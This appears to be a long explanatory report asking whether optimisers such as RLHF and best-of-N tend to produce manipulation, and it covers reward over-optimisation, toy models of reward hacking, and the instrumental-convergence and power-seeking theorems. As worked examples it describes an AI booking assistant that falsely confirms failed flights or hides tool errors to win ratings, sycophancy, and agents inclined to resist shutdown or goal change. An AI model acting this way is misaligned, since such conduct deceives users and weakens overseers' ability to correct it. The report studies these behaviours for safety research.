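# Do capable optimisers tend to find manipulative strategies by default?

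## What the question means

Many AI systems learn from signals that people produce, such as ratings, clicks, purchases and hours watched. A system can raise such a score by doing its job better, or by changing what people believe, feel or choose so that they rate the same work more highly. AI safety researchers ask whether strong training methods tend to produce manipulation even when nobody wants it. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as manipulation, which process is doing the optimising, and what "by default" means.

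Suppose a customer asks an AI assistant to book a flight to New York, and the airline's booking tool returns an error. The customer sees the chat but not the error. The customer then rates the chat with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the developer uses these ratings to train the next version. An assistant that admits the error tends to get a thumbs down. One that writes "your flight is booked" tends to get a thumbs up, because the customer will only find out the truth later. A subtler assistant asks whether the customer really wants to travel in this weather, and never mentions the failed booking. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to write more of it) on simulated customers like this one, and it learned both behaviours.

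The share of thumbs up is the *objective* here, the quantity that the procedure is designed to increase. If the objective were an error rate, the procedure would be designed to reduce it. The assistant's *policy* is the rule that determines what it writes in each situation. In a modern system the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training means changing those numbers.

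Gradient-based training calculates, for each parameter, whether a small increase would improve or worsen the score. It then moves every parameter slightly in the better direction and repeats this many times. Reinforcement learning applies the same idea to behaviour. The model tries something and receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. If a customer gives a thumbs up to "your flight is booked" after the booking tool has failed, the model becomes slightly more likely to say it the next time the tool fails, regardless of why the customer liked it.

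Best-of-N is a cruder search that does not change the model's parameters. It draws N answers from the model and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. Suppose the model writes a false confirmation in 1 per cent of its answers. The chance that a batch of N answers contains at least one is 1 − 0.99^N, or about 15 per cent for 16 answers and 63 per cent for 100. If the batch contains one, a scorer that rates false confirmations above other answers will select it. Evolutionary search works on a population of policies instead. It repeatedly discards the low scorers and copies the high scorers with random changes.

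All of these procedures select behaviour by its score alone. A developer who wants honest bookings but scores the system on customer satisfaction will get whatever behaviour satisfies customers, whether or not it is honest. Researchers use *reward hacking* to mean scoring well in a way the designers did not want, and call feedback *gameable* when harmful or misleading behaviour can raise the score.

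### Two optimisers

"Optimiser" can refer to the training process or to the model it produces, and people often switch between the two meanings when arguing about manipulation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) separates them by defining an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, even though it keeps water in very well, because its designer did the searching. A training algorithm does qualify because it searches through parameter settings, but the model it produces may or may not.

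*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls the training algorithm the base optimiser and a trained network that runs its own search a mesa-optimiser. A mesa-optimiser's objective is whatever produced good scores during training, and it can differ from the one the programmers wrote down. The paper compares training to evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced both plants, which don't plan, and humans, who do plan and sometimes choose not to have children.

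Abram Demski objected in *Selection vs Control* that this definition covers selection but not control. A selection process can try out many candidates and keep the best, while a control system, such as a thermostat, gets only one attempt and adjusts as it goes. The objection has some force for manipulation, because a conversation is more like control. A model might handle a customer skilfully without running anything that looks like an explicit search.

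Suppose the booking assistant confirms a flight that does not exist. Training may have strengthened a habit of answering error messages with cheerful confirmations, without any planning. Or the model may predict how the customer would react to several replies and choose the lie because it would please them. We can't distinguish these cases from the ratings, because the reply is the same in both. Mallen and Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes reinforcement learning as a process that strengthens whichever internal patterns caused the rewarded behaviour. It can therefore strengthen a habit, a drive for high ratings, or a long-term aim that needs high ratings to survive training, provided they all lead to the same words.

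The two behave differently in new situations. If the developer puts the tool's log on the customer's screen, a model with a fixed habit will keep confirming flights that don't exist, while a model that plans around the customer's reaction has reason to stop. The planning model could also find a manipulation that training never rewarded.

Direct tests for planning of this sort are recent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions were more inclined to do what the grader wanted. So a model can come to act on what it believes its grader wants, though this still falls short of deceiving the grader.

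### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery that plants a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and pressure that falls short of coercion. Each family has counterexamples. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lays out four axes along which definitions differ (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) without choosing one definition.

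A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. For manipulation, this means that the system's action affects its score through its effect on a person. The booking assistant has such an incentive, since the false sentence changes what the customer believes and the belief changes the rating. But a system need not act on an incentive, and Carroll and colleagues list several reasons why it might not: limited data, too little training, a model with too little capacity, and a search that settles on a merely decent policy. Manipulation can also arise with no incentive to influence anyone, because language models imitate text in which people manipulate each other. The *horizon*, or how far into the future consequences count towards the system's score, also matters. A video recommender cannot addict a viewer with one recommendation, but it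 might with many.

They use *intent* to mean something less demanding than a human motive. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. One formal test they discuss counts an action as intended if the system performed it, had alternatives, and expected none of them to do better by its own standards. Applying that test requires access to the model's representation of the world, which nobody can simply read out of a language model. A more practical approach is to change how the system's actions affect the world and watch whether its policy adapts. Showing the customer the tool's log would be one such test.

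*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, because influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. But people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative even though they are hard to miss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Covertness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether a system influenced them can nudge them towards saying yes.

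Judging *harm* requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. People's tastes and opinions change even without software, often for the better, and deciding which changes count as damage is partly a political judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by distinguishing two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to reason and decide, and by the paper's definition all manipulation causes it. Outcome harm is a change in belief or behaviour against the person's own interests, which manipulation may or may not cause. The paper's measurements follow the same division. *Propensity* is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and *efficacy* is how often people's beliefs or behaviour change as a result. In the experiments, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

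Whether the booking assistant counts as manipulative depends on which criteria the definition includes. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton et al., 2021) calls a system's communication manipulative if a human registers it and responds in a way that benefits the system, because it bypassed the human's deliberation, the human adopted a faulty mental state, or the system penalised refusal. "Benefits" here means a lower loss or a higher reward. This definition requires neither intent nor harm to the human, so an assistant that lies purely from habit still manipulates its customers. Other definitions require the influence to be both intentional and hidden, so the same lies do not count until someone shows that the model planned them. Leaving out intent has a drawback too, because a model that tells one rewarded lie by chance while trying out behaviours in training then counts as a manipulator.

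Definitions of manipulation can also be so wide that the answer is almost automatically yes. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) counts bribes, threats, deception and even rational persuasion as manipulation, so an assistant that argued honestly for an earlier flight would be manipulating the user. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give tutoring software as a counterexample, because its purpose is to change what pupils believe.

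In this report, manipulation means influencing someone by bypassing their reasoning, for example through false impressions, pressure or a known weakness, whether or not anything planned it. The definition leaves out intent because the question is about what optimisers tend to do by default, and a training process has no plan to find. Intent and harm have to be established separately in each case. Kenton and colleagues take a similar position and acknowledge that their definition is broad. It includes sad stories, jokes that depend on a brief false belief, and graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs. They accept this because they would rather know about such influence than miss it.

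### Persuasion, deception, coercion and sycophancy

*Rational persuasion* works through relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can examine, and it succeeds only if those facts and reasons withstand examination. An assistant persuades rationally when it reports the failed booking and recommends a later flight because it is cheaper.

*Deception* is narrower than manipulation. Kenton and colleagues borrow their account from biologists who study animal signals. On this account, a sender deceives a receiver when the receiver responds to a signal in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the signal meant a certain thing, but that thing is false. The customer reads "your flight is booked", stops looking for tickets and presses thumbs up, which would be sensible if the ticket existed. Many philosophical definitions require an intention to deceive, but this account does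 not. It distinguishes deception from error by whether the sender benefits, so an assistant that gets a departure time wrong and gains nothing by it has made a mistake. Kenton and colleagues also count withholding a signal, so an assistant can deceive by staying silent about the failed tool call.

Manipulation need not involve any falsehood. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes. The question about the weather in New York is another example.

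*Coercion* reduces a person's acceptable options to one but leaves their reasoning intact, as when someone hands over a wallet at gunpoint. Its border with manipulation is not clear. Kenton and colleagues count threats as manipulation, and pressure accounts place manipulation on a scale between rational persuasion and coercion.

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering people at the cost of accuracy or good advice. It partly overlaps with manipulation. Flattery that earns a better rating by playing on the wish for approval is manipulative in the sense above, but a model that echoes a user's politics because its training text is full of polite agreement may not be influencing the user at all. The phantom flight lie flatters nobody, so a test for sycophancy would miss it.

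### Three readings of "by default"

The claim that capable optimisers manipulate by default can mean at least three things.

The *incentive reading* is that the usual objectives score manipulation higher than honest conduct. This is a claim about scoring rules and the people who supply the scores. In the booking example, it means that the assistant gets a higher average rating after hiding a failure than after admitting it. Researchers can sometimes establish this by analysis, without training anything.

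On the *discovery reading*, the claim is that an optimiser will find the manipulative strategy without instructions to manipulate or planted examples. Where the optimiser starts and how it searches both matter, because a thumbs up can't reinforce a false confirmation that the model never produces. Williams and colleagues say manipulation was not inevitable even with customers who rewarded it, because their model began with safety training and could reach new behaviour only through random variation in its answers. The discovery reading also applies to a trained model that pursues a goal, where the question is whether the model turns to manipulation on its own when manipulation would help.

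On the *prevalence reading*, most capable systems that developers build with present methods do manipulate people. This is a claim about real systems, so its truth depends on what developers choose to measure and how hard they work to suppress bad behaviour. Stuart Armstrong makes a similarly broad claim in *Plausibly, almost every powerful algorithm would be manipulative*, but he bases it on an argument about the advantages of manipulation, not on a survey.

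Evidence for one reading can have no bearing on the others. A proof that some objective rewards lying supports the incentive reading for that objective, but does not show whether training ever leads a model to lie. If experimenters train a model on simulated customers who all reward lies, and it learns to lie, they have shown discovery under an incentive that they supplied themselves, but not how many real products contain such an incentive. A survey that found little manipulation in deployed assistants would count against prevalence, but would be consistent with a strong incentive that developers work hard to counteract. Frequent manipulation might come from imitating human text, in which case it would be weak evidence about optimisation.

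Akbulut and colleagues tested their model under explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. In other runs, they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive. The runs with explicit instructions show which tactics the model can use. Only the hidden-goal runs help show whether it manipulates unasked, and even then the experimenters chose the goal.

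## What makes an optimiser capable, and what more optimisation does

Researchers call an optimiser "capable" for at least four reasons. It may select harder for a high score, try more kinds of behaviour, be scored on consequences further into the future, or have more information about people. Developers can change these separately, and each can make manipulation more or less likely.

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a procedure favours high-scoring behaviour over what the starting model would have done. Best-of-64 applies more pressure than best-of-16, and a long training run usually applies more than a short one. More pressure makes lying more common if the scorer rewards it, and less common if the scorer detects and penalises it.

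*Exploration* determines which behaviours the procedure tries. Wider exploration makes training more likely to find the booking assistant's false confirmation, and also more likely to find an honest behaviour that pleases customers just as much, such as trying the booking tool again or finding a seat with another airline.

A longer *horizon* could remove the incentive to lie about the booking. The lie raises the score if only the chat counts, but would probably lower it overall if what happens at the airport counts too. However, a long horizon also rewards slow kinds of influence, such as making the customer dependent on the assistant or discouraging them from ever checking with the airline.

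*Knowledge of people* can also help a model either manipulate them or serve them. A model that can predict how customers react could choose the wording that stops them from checking, or it might work out that a customer has a wedding to get to and would happily take the train. Language models pick up much of this knowledge from human text before anyone trains them with rewards, so developers can't easily withhold it.

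### When pressure makes a behaviour more common

Pressure has the most exact theory of the four. Much of it concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training pushes the language model towards answers the reward model scores highly. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) take the reward as given and work out when optimising it makes a behaviour more common. They study sycophancy, but their first three theorems apply to any behaviour measurable in an answer, including manipulation.

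Write x for a prompt, y for an answer and r(x, y) for the reward that the answer earns. The starting model produces each answer with probability π_base(y | x). Let g(x, y) be 1 if the answer is manipulative and 0 if it isn't. Developers usually hold the trained model near the starting model, by choosing the policy π that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the starting one, and is zero if the two are identical. The number β is the pressure, and a larger β means a smaller penalty for this movement.

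The policy that maximises this quantity has a simple form:

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, and it makes the probabilities sum to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e^β, which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 4.

Theorem 1 follows from this formula:

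average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is over the starting model's answers. Since Z is always positive, training at pressure β makes manipulation more common exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that manipulative answers tend to have higher values of e^(βr), a function that rises with the reward. Equivalently, if manipulation is a yes-or-no behaviour, training multiplies the odds of a manipulative answer by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among manipulative answers and m₀ is the average among the others.

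Theorem 2 covers weak pressure. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so ordinary average reward determines whether manipulation becomes more or less common. If manipulation covaries positively with the reward itself, on average across prompts, then training at any pressure below some threshold makes manipulation more common.

Best-of-N has its own version. Let U(y) be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y, so that the median answer has U = 0.5. Ignoring ties, Theorem 3 gives

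average of g after selection − average of g before = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U^(N−1) again rises with the reward, and it becomes very steep as N grows. With N = 64, an answer at the 99th percentile has a weight of about 0.53, while the median answer's weight is practically zero. The result of strong selection therefore depends almost entirely on what the highest-scoring answers are like.

### Three illustrations

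The next three examples are illustrations with invented numbers. In each, 2 per cent of the starting model's answers are manipulative.

If 2 per cent of a model's answers are manipulative and these always score higher than honest ones, best-of-N sampling returns a manipulative answer with probability 1 − 0.98^N, which is 28 per cent at N = 16 and 73 per cent at N = 64.

If manipulative answers have the same distribution of rewards as the rest, the covariance is zero, and their share stays at 2 per cent under any amount of optimisation pressure.

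In the last example, every honest answer scores 1, while a manipulative answer scores 2 one time in ten and otherwise 0, perhaps because most customers see through the attempt and a few are delighted. Weak pressure makes manipulative answers rarer because they average only 0.2, but strong pressure makes them more common because they get all the highest scores. The switch comes where m₁ = 0.9 + 0.1e^(2β) equals m₀ = e^β. This happens when e^β is 1, which means no pressure, and again when e^β is 9, so the switch is at β = ln 9, about 2.2. Below that, the manipulative share dips to about 1.2 per cent. It then reaches 10 per cent at β = 4 and 45 per cent at β = 6.

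Best-of-N gives the same pattern:

| Share of returned answers that are manipulative | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative answers always score highest | 2% | 4% | 28% | 73% |
| Manipulative answers score like the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Manipulative answers earn 2 one time in ten, otherwise 0 | 2% | 0.4% | 3% | 12% |

In the last case, a developer who tested only best-of-2 would see manipulation fall by more than three quarters, and might reasonably but wrongly expect it to keep falling. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, where a few correct answers earn exceptionally high rewards, and weak optimisation increases sycophancy but strong optimisation reduces it.

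They also point out that training changes little if the starting model is already confident of the truth and almost never agrees with a false belief. This holds for a fixed, moderate amount of optimisation pressure. Starting with such a model offers less protection against strong pressure, since best-of-64 raised a starting share of only 2 per cent to 73 per cent in the first example.

### How often reward models favour agreement

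The theorems don't show whether real reward models score bad behaviour higher. Shapira and colleagues tested this with factual questions where the user either suggests a wrong answer, such as that muscle can turn into fat, or challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all 128 using public reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

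The three reward models gave correcting answers a higher average reward on most prompts, but they gave agreeing answers a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent. The share was similar for all three, so the larger models were no better in this respect.

The researchers then checked whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They took a separate language model, drew N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The same model was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

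This supports the incentive reading for a large minority of prompts, but it is evidence against a general rule that pressure produces dishonesty. The researchers obtained the agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user, which may also have made those answers warmer and more confident. They didn't control for length or tone, so some of the gap may reflect style. Also, agreeing with a user's mistake is only sometimes manipulation.

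The gap can come from the people who compare the answers. Reward models usually assume that the probability of one answer beating another is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between their rewards. If people's choices fit that assumption, agreeing answers get a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of an agreeing answer beating a correcting one are positive. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth wins only 1 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers then win about 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but their average reward is lower because the average log-odds are slightly negative.

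Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person shares the mistaken belief. They did not test this. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings from users would be a riskier signal than ratings from independent reviewers.

They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of each agreeing answer if that number is positive, and nothing otherwise. In the third illustration, the same penalty on manipulative answers would be zero up to β = ln 9 and about 0.43 at β = 4. The correction requires a detector for the bad behaviour, which is difficult to build because selective framing can look much like neutrality. A model trained to score well may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

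### Strategies that the starting model doesn't show

All three theorems describe optimisation that reweights answers the starting model already gives. An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward. The theorems therefore don't show when an optimiser will discover a new way to manipulate people, which is the central issue for the discovery reading.

A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, but training can directly reward only the text it samples. If a trick appears once in a million answers, a run that draws 100,000 answers from the starting model has only about a 10 per cent chance of producing it. But training changes the model a little after each batch, and this can make behaviour that was very rare at the start likely enough to be sampled. An assistant might first learn to be vague about a failed booking, then to imply that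 the booking went through, and only later to invent a confirmation number.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, uses simple simulations to study a policy with only a few possible actions. At each step, the push towards an action depends on its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. If two actions earn the same reward, the one that starts out more likely gets the bigger push, becomes even more likely, and eventually takes over. When training uses small random batches, luck in the first few draws can determine which one takes over.

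The group also simulated a conflict between honest work and cheating. The model can solve 80 per cent of its tasks honestly, for an average reward of 0.8, while a hack always earns the full reward of 1. If the model starts by failing 68 per cent of the time, working honestly 30 per cent of the time and hacking 2 per cent of the time, the average reward is 0.26. Training then pushes the model towards honest work about eleven times as strongly as towards the hack, so it learns honest work first. Once the failures disappear, leaving 98 per cent honest work and 2 per cent hacking, the average reward is 0.804. Honest work now earns slightly less than average, so training starts to move the model towards the hack.

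In the idealised version of this simulation, with no randomness in sampling, training always ends in the hack if it continues long enough. A good starting point delays this. Better task skills would help more, because the hack would have no advantage if the model could solve every task honestly. In the booking example, an assistant with such skills could nearly always find the customer a real flight. Geodesic presents the simulations as aids to intuition, not as evidence about language models.

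*Physics of RL* uses another toy model to study when training will make reward-seeking common if it starts out rare. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on it. It can take over if it gives better results from the start, or if the model gets better at it faster than it gets better at the task by other means. Variety in the training tasks also favours reward-seeking, because reasoning about the grader can help in all of them, whereas a trick that works in one task has to compete with other tricks for that task. In the simulations, enough variety made up for a very low starting probability. Reward-seeking need not be manipulative, but a model that routinely works out what its rater wants to hear could do the same with people and topics that never came up in training. The toy model rests on assumptions that its author calls unrealistic, including that practising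 a task without thinking about reward never improves the model's performance when it does think about reward.

Researchers have begun to measure these forces in real training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the safety lab Apollo Research with members of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common and checks it on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

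### Over-optimised reward models

Before this theory existed, experiments had shown that more optimisation pressure can first help and then hurt. The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices, and then optimised language models against these imitations.

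The imitation's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The true score followed these curves closely:

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. The best-of-N divergence itself is log N − (N − 1)/N, so it grows very slowly with N. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, then confirmed it up to 60,000.

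Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall by itself. If the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise of equal size, about half of any apparent gain is real, so under ordinary assumptions the true score still goes up. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to unusual answers unlike those the reward model saw in training. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which could be true of ordinary answers, and then give the highest scores to absurdly long ones.

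Larger reward models and more comparison data reduced the problem, and a larger language model did not make it worse. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true score at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between apparent and true scores. However, this comparison covers only two small models.

These experiments are weak evidence about manipulation, because they involved no person to manipulate. Gao and colleagues say that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that are. They also left out a more relevant kind of error, in which human raters prefer an answer that only appears to do what they want. They cite an earlier example of a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

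*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning still fitted well, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true score.

More feedback helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) that, in a simplified setting, the achievable true gain grows like the square root of either the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit set by the data by only about 40 per cent. The square-root pattern fitted their experiments well, using up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-N with N up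 to 8,192, again with a large reward model in place of people.

The decline is also partly avoidable. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used best-of-N on school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent at N = 512. They then trained a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features, and lowered the score of any answer whose features it predicted poorly, since a poor prediction suggests an unusual answer. With this penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6 per cent and fell only to 81.1 per cent at N = 512.

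That penalty may work less well against manipulation, because it catches answers that look strange, and flattery or a confident false assurance can look ordinary in text that people write. If raters prefer such answers, a reward model that scores them highly has predicted the raters correctly, so there is no error for the penalty to correct.

### Sudden shifts as agents grow more capable

Manipulation might also appear abruptly, with little sign of it in weaker systems. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for sudden changes in agents that control simulated traffic, set pandemic restrictions, give insulin or play the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies of different sizes on nine flawed objectives, each close to what a designer might really want. Larger policies did worse by the true objective in five of the nine cases, and in four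 of those the drop came suddenly at a certain size.

In one traffic simulation, the designer wants short journey times, but the agent's objective is a high average speed. The agent controls some of the cars joining a motorway. Small policies let these cars merge, which briefly slows the other traffic. Larger policies stop them on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway never have to slow down. This raises the average speed, but the stopped cars never finish their journeys.

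This can happen even when the two objectives don't openly conflict. In most of the environments tested, the flawed objective and the true one were positively correlated, even in the behaviour of agents exploiting the flaw. So a developer who confirms that high customer ratings usually accompany good service has not ruled out a strategy that gets high ratings without good service.

Pan and colleagues define optimisation power as the range of policies that an agent can effectively search, and they vary it through model size, training time, and the precision of the agent's actions and observations. These didn't always have the same effect. In a version of Riverraid whose objective gave too little weight to smooth flying, larger models caused no decline, but longer training did, after both scores had improved together for a time. Geodesic's simulated policy likewise learns honest work first and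 can turn sharply towards the hack after more training steps.

In another version of Riverraid, greater capability raised the true score. The flawed objective rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true objective was the game's own score. Larger models flew more skilfully, survived longer and collected more points by passing checkpoints. The experiments show that new exploits can appear suddenly, but since none of the nine objectives involved influencing a person, they don't show that manipulation will be among them.

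## Instrumental convergence: the argument, the theorems and the objections

An argument that predates these experiments suggests that an agent that deals with people would have a reason to influence them, whatever its goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer obstacles, and people control a good deal of both.

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid being harmed and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, and expected them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted". An agent that books flights and an agent that proves theorems both have to stay switched on to do their work, so the argument doesn't require an AI system to resemble a human or to dislike anyone.

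The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual form in 2012. He argued that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes and criticises this passage. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* lists Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals as self-preservation, goal preservation, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers often group these together as power.

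Bostrom also held that intelligence doesn't determine what an agent wants (the *orthogonality thesis*), so a brilliant system might care only about making paperclips. Combined with instrumental convergence, this seems to mean that we can guess some of what a future system will do to achieve its goals, even if we have no idea what those goals are.

### The extra step to manipulation

Influence over people follows fairly directly from Bostrom's list, although he doesn't include it. People hold the bank cards, grant access to accounts, and decide whether an AI system keeps running and whether to retrain it. An agent that can change those decisions can get resources, stay in operation and keep its goals.

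The step from influence to manipulation is harder to justify, because honest argument is also influence. If the booking assistant needs a passport number to complete a reservation, it can say so, and most customers will supply it. Manipulation helps the assistant only where the truth wouldn't persuade, for example where the customer would rather give up and try another company. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes a similar point about power. In a group of friends so deferential that they accept whatever pizza toppings anyone suggests, each has complete power over the order, and nobody has to take it from anyone else. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

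So the argument applies when a person is in the way of the agent's goal, the truth wouldn't persuade them, and manipulation is unlikely to backfire. Such situations are far more common than opportunities to seize power. The booking assistant may be in one whenever the booking tool fails.

### Power, permutations and options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into theorems. They work with Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The agent is in one of finitely many states, and its actions move it between them, possibly at random. A reward function R gives each state s a reward R(s). A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so a γ close to 1 means a long horizon. An optimal policy earns the highest possible total discounted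 reward, and V*(s) is that total when the agent starts in state s.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by averaging over reward functions:

power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't do anything about the state it is already in. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A state that the agent can never leave, such as being switched off, has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to a neighbouring state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

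These numbers depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the average includes only a reward for being switched off, the switched-off state has the most power. To get round this, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and reassign its rewards to the states in every possible order. Each reassignment is a *permutation* of the original.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example based on Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die, or escape and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is worth 10 in two of the six possible orders, and a piece of fruit is worth 10 in the other four, so escaping is best in two thirds of the orders.

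When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another, they mean that, for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first action as favour the second. This definition counts the permutations without weighting them by how often designers or training processes produce each one. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

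Most reward functions favour the action that keeps more options open. Suppose an agent can go left or right and can't come back. Going right keeps more options open, in the theorems' sense, if the futures available on the right include a copy of every future available on the left, with the states relabelled, and at least one useful extra. For any reward function that favours going left, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that favours going right. Different left-favouring functions produce different right-favouring ones, so the left-favouring functions can't outnumber the right-favouring ones. A similar argument shows that the state with more options has more power for most reward functions.

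They also prove that agents maximising their average reward over an endless future tend to end up in the larger of two sets of possible resting places, provided the larger contains a copy of the smaller. Models of this kind often represent being switched off as a single state with no exits, while staying on gives access to many others, so staying on is optimal for most reward functions. However, the link between power and optimal behaviour isn't perfect, since in one of their environments gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

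Turner and colleagues say they don't yet have a formal account of when power-seeking takes power away from others. Applying the theorems to manipulation would require showing that manipulating a person leaves the agent with more options than being honest with them, which may not be true. A customer who discovers at the airport that the ticket doesn't exist might close the account, leaving the assistant with fewer options than if it had admitted the error. Where people easily discover lies and the agent has a long horizon, the same theorems could be a reason to expect honesty.

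### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli show that the tendency depends on whether the process that produces an agent's decisions can be *retargeted*, not on whether the agent finds the best possible policy, which real agents rarely do. A process can be retargeted if changing its input, such as the reward function, changes what the agent ends up doing. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. Suppose that every input that leads to A has n permutations that lead to B, and that no two inputs share any of these permutations. Then at least n times as many inputs lead to B as to A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

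The theorem covers some very crude decision-makers. An agent that reads a number from 1 to 6 and runs into the ghost only on a 1 will survive for five of the six numbers, without wanting anything. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that runs into the ghost whatever number it reads, a kind of decision-maker Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn".

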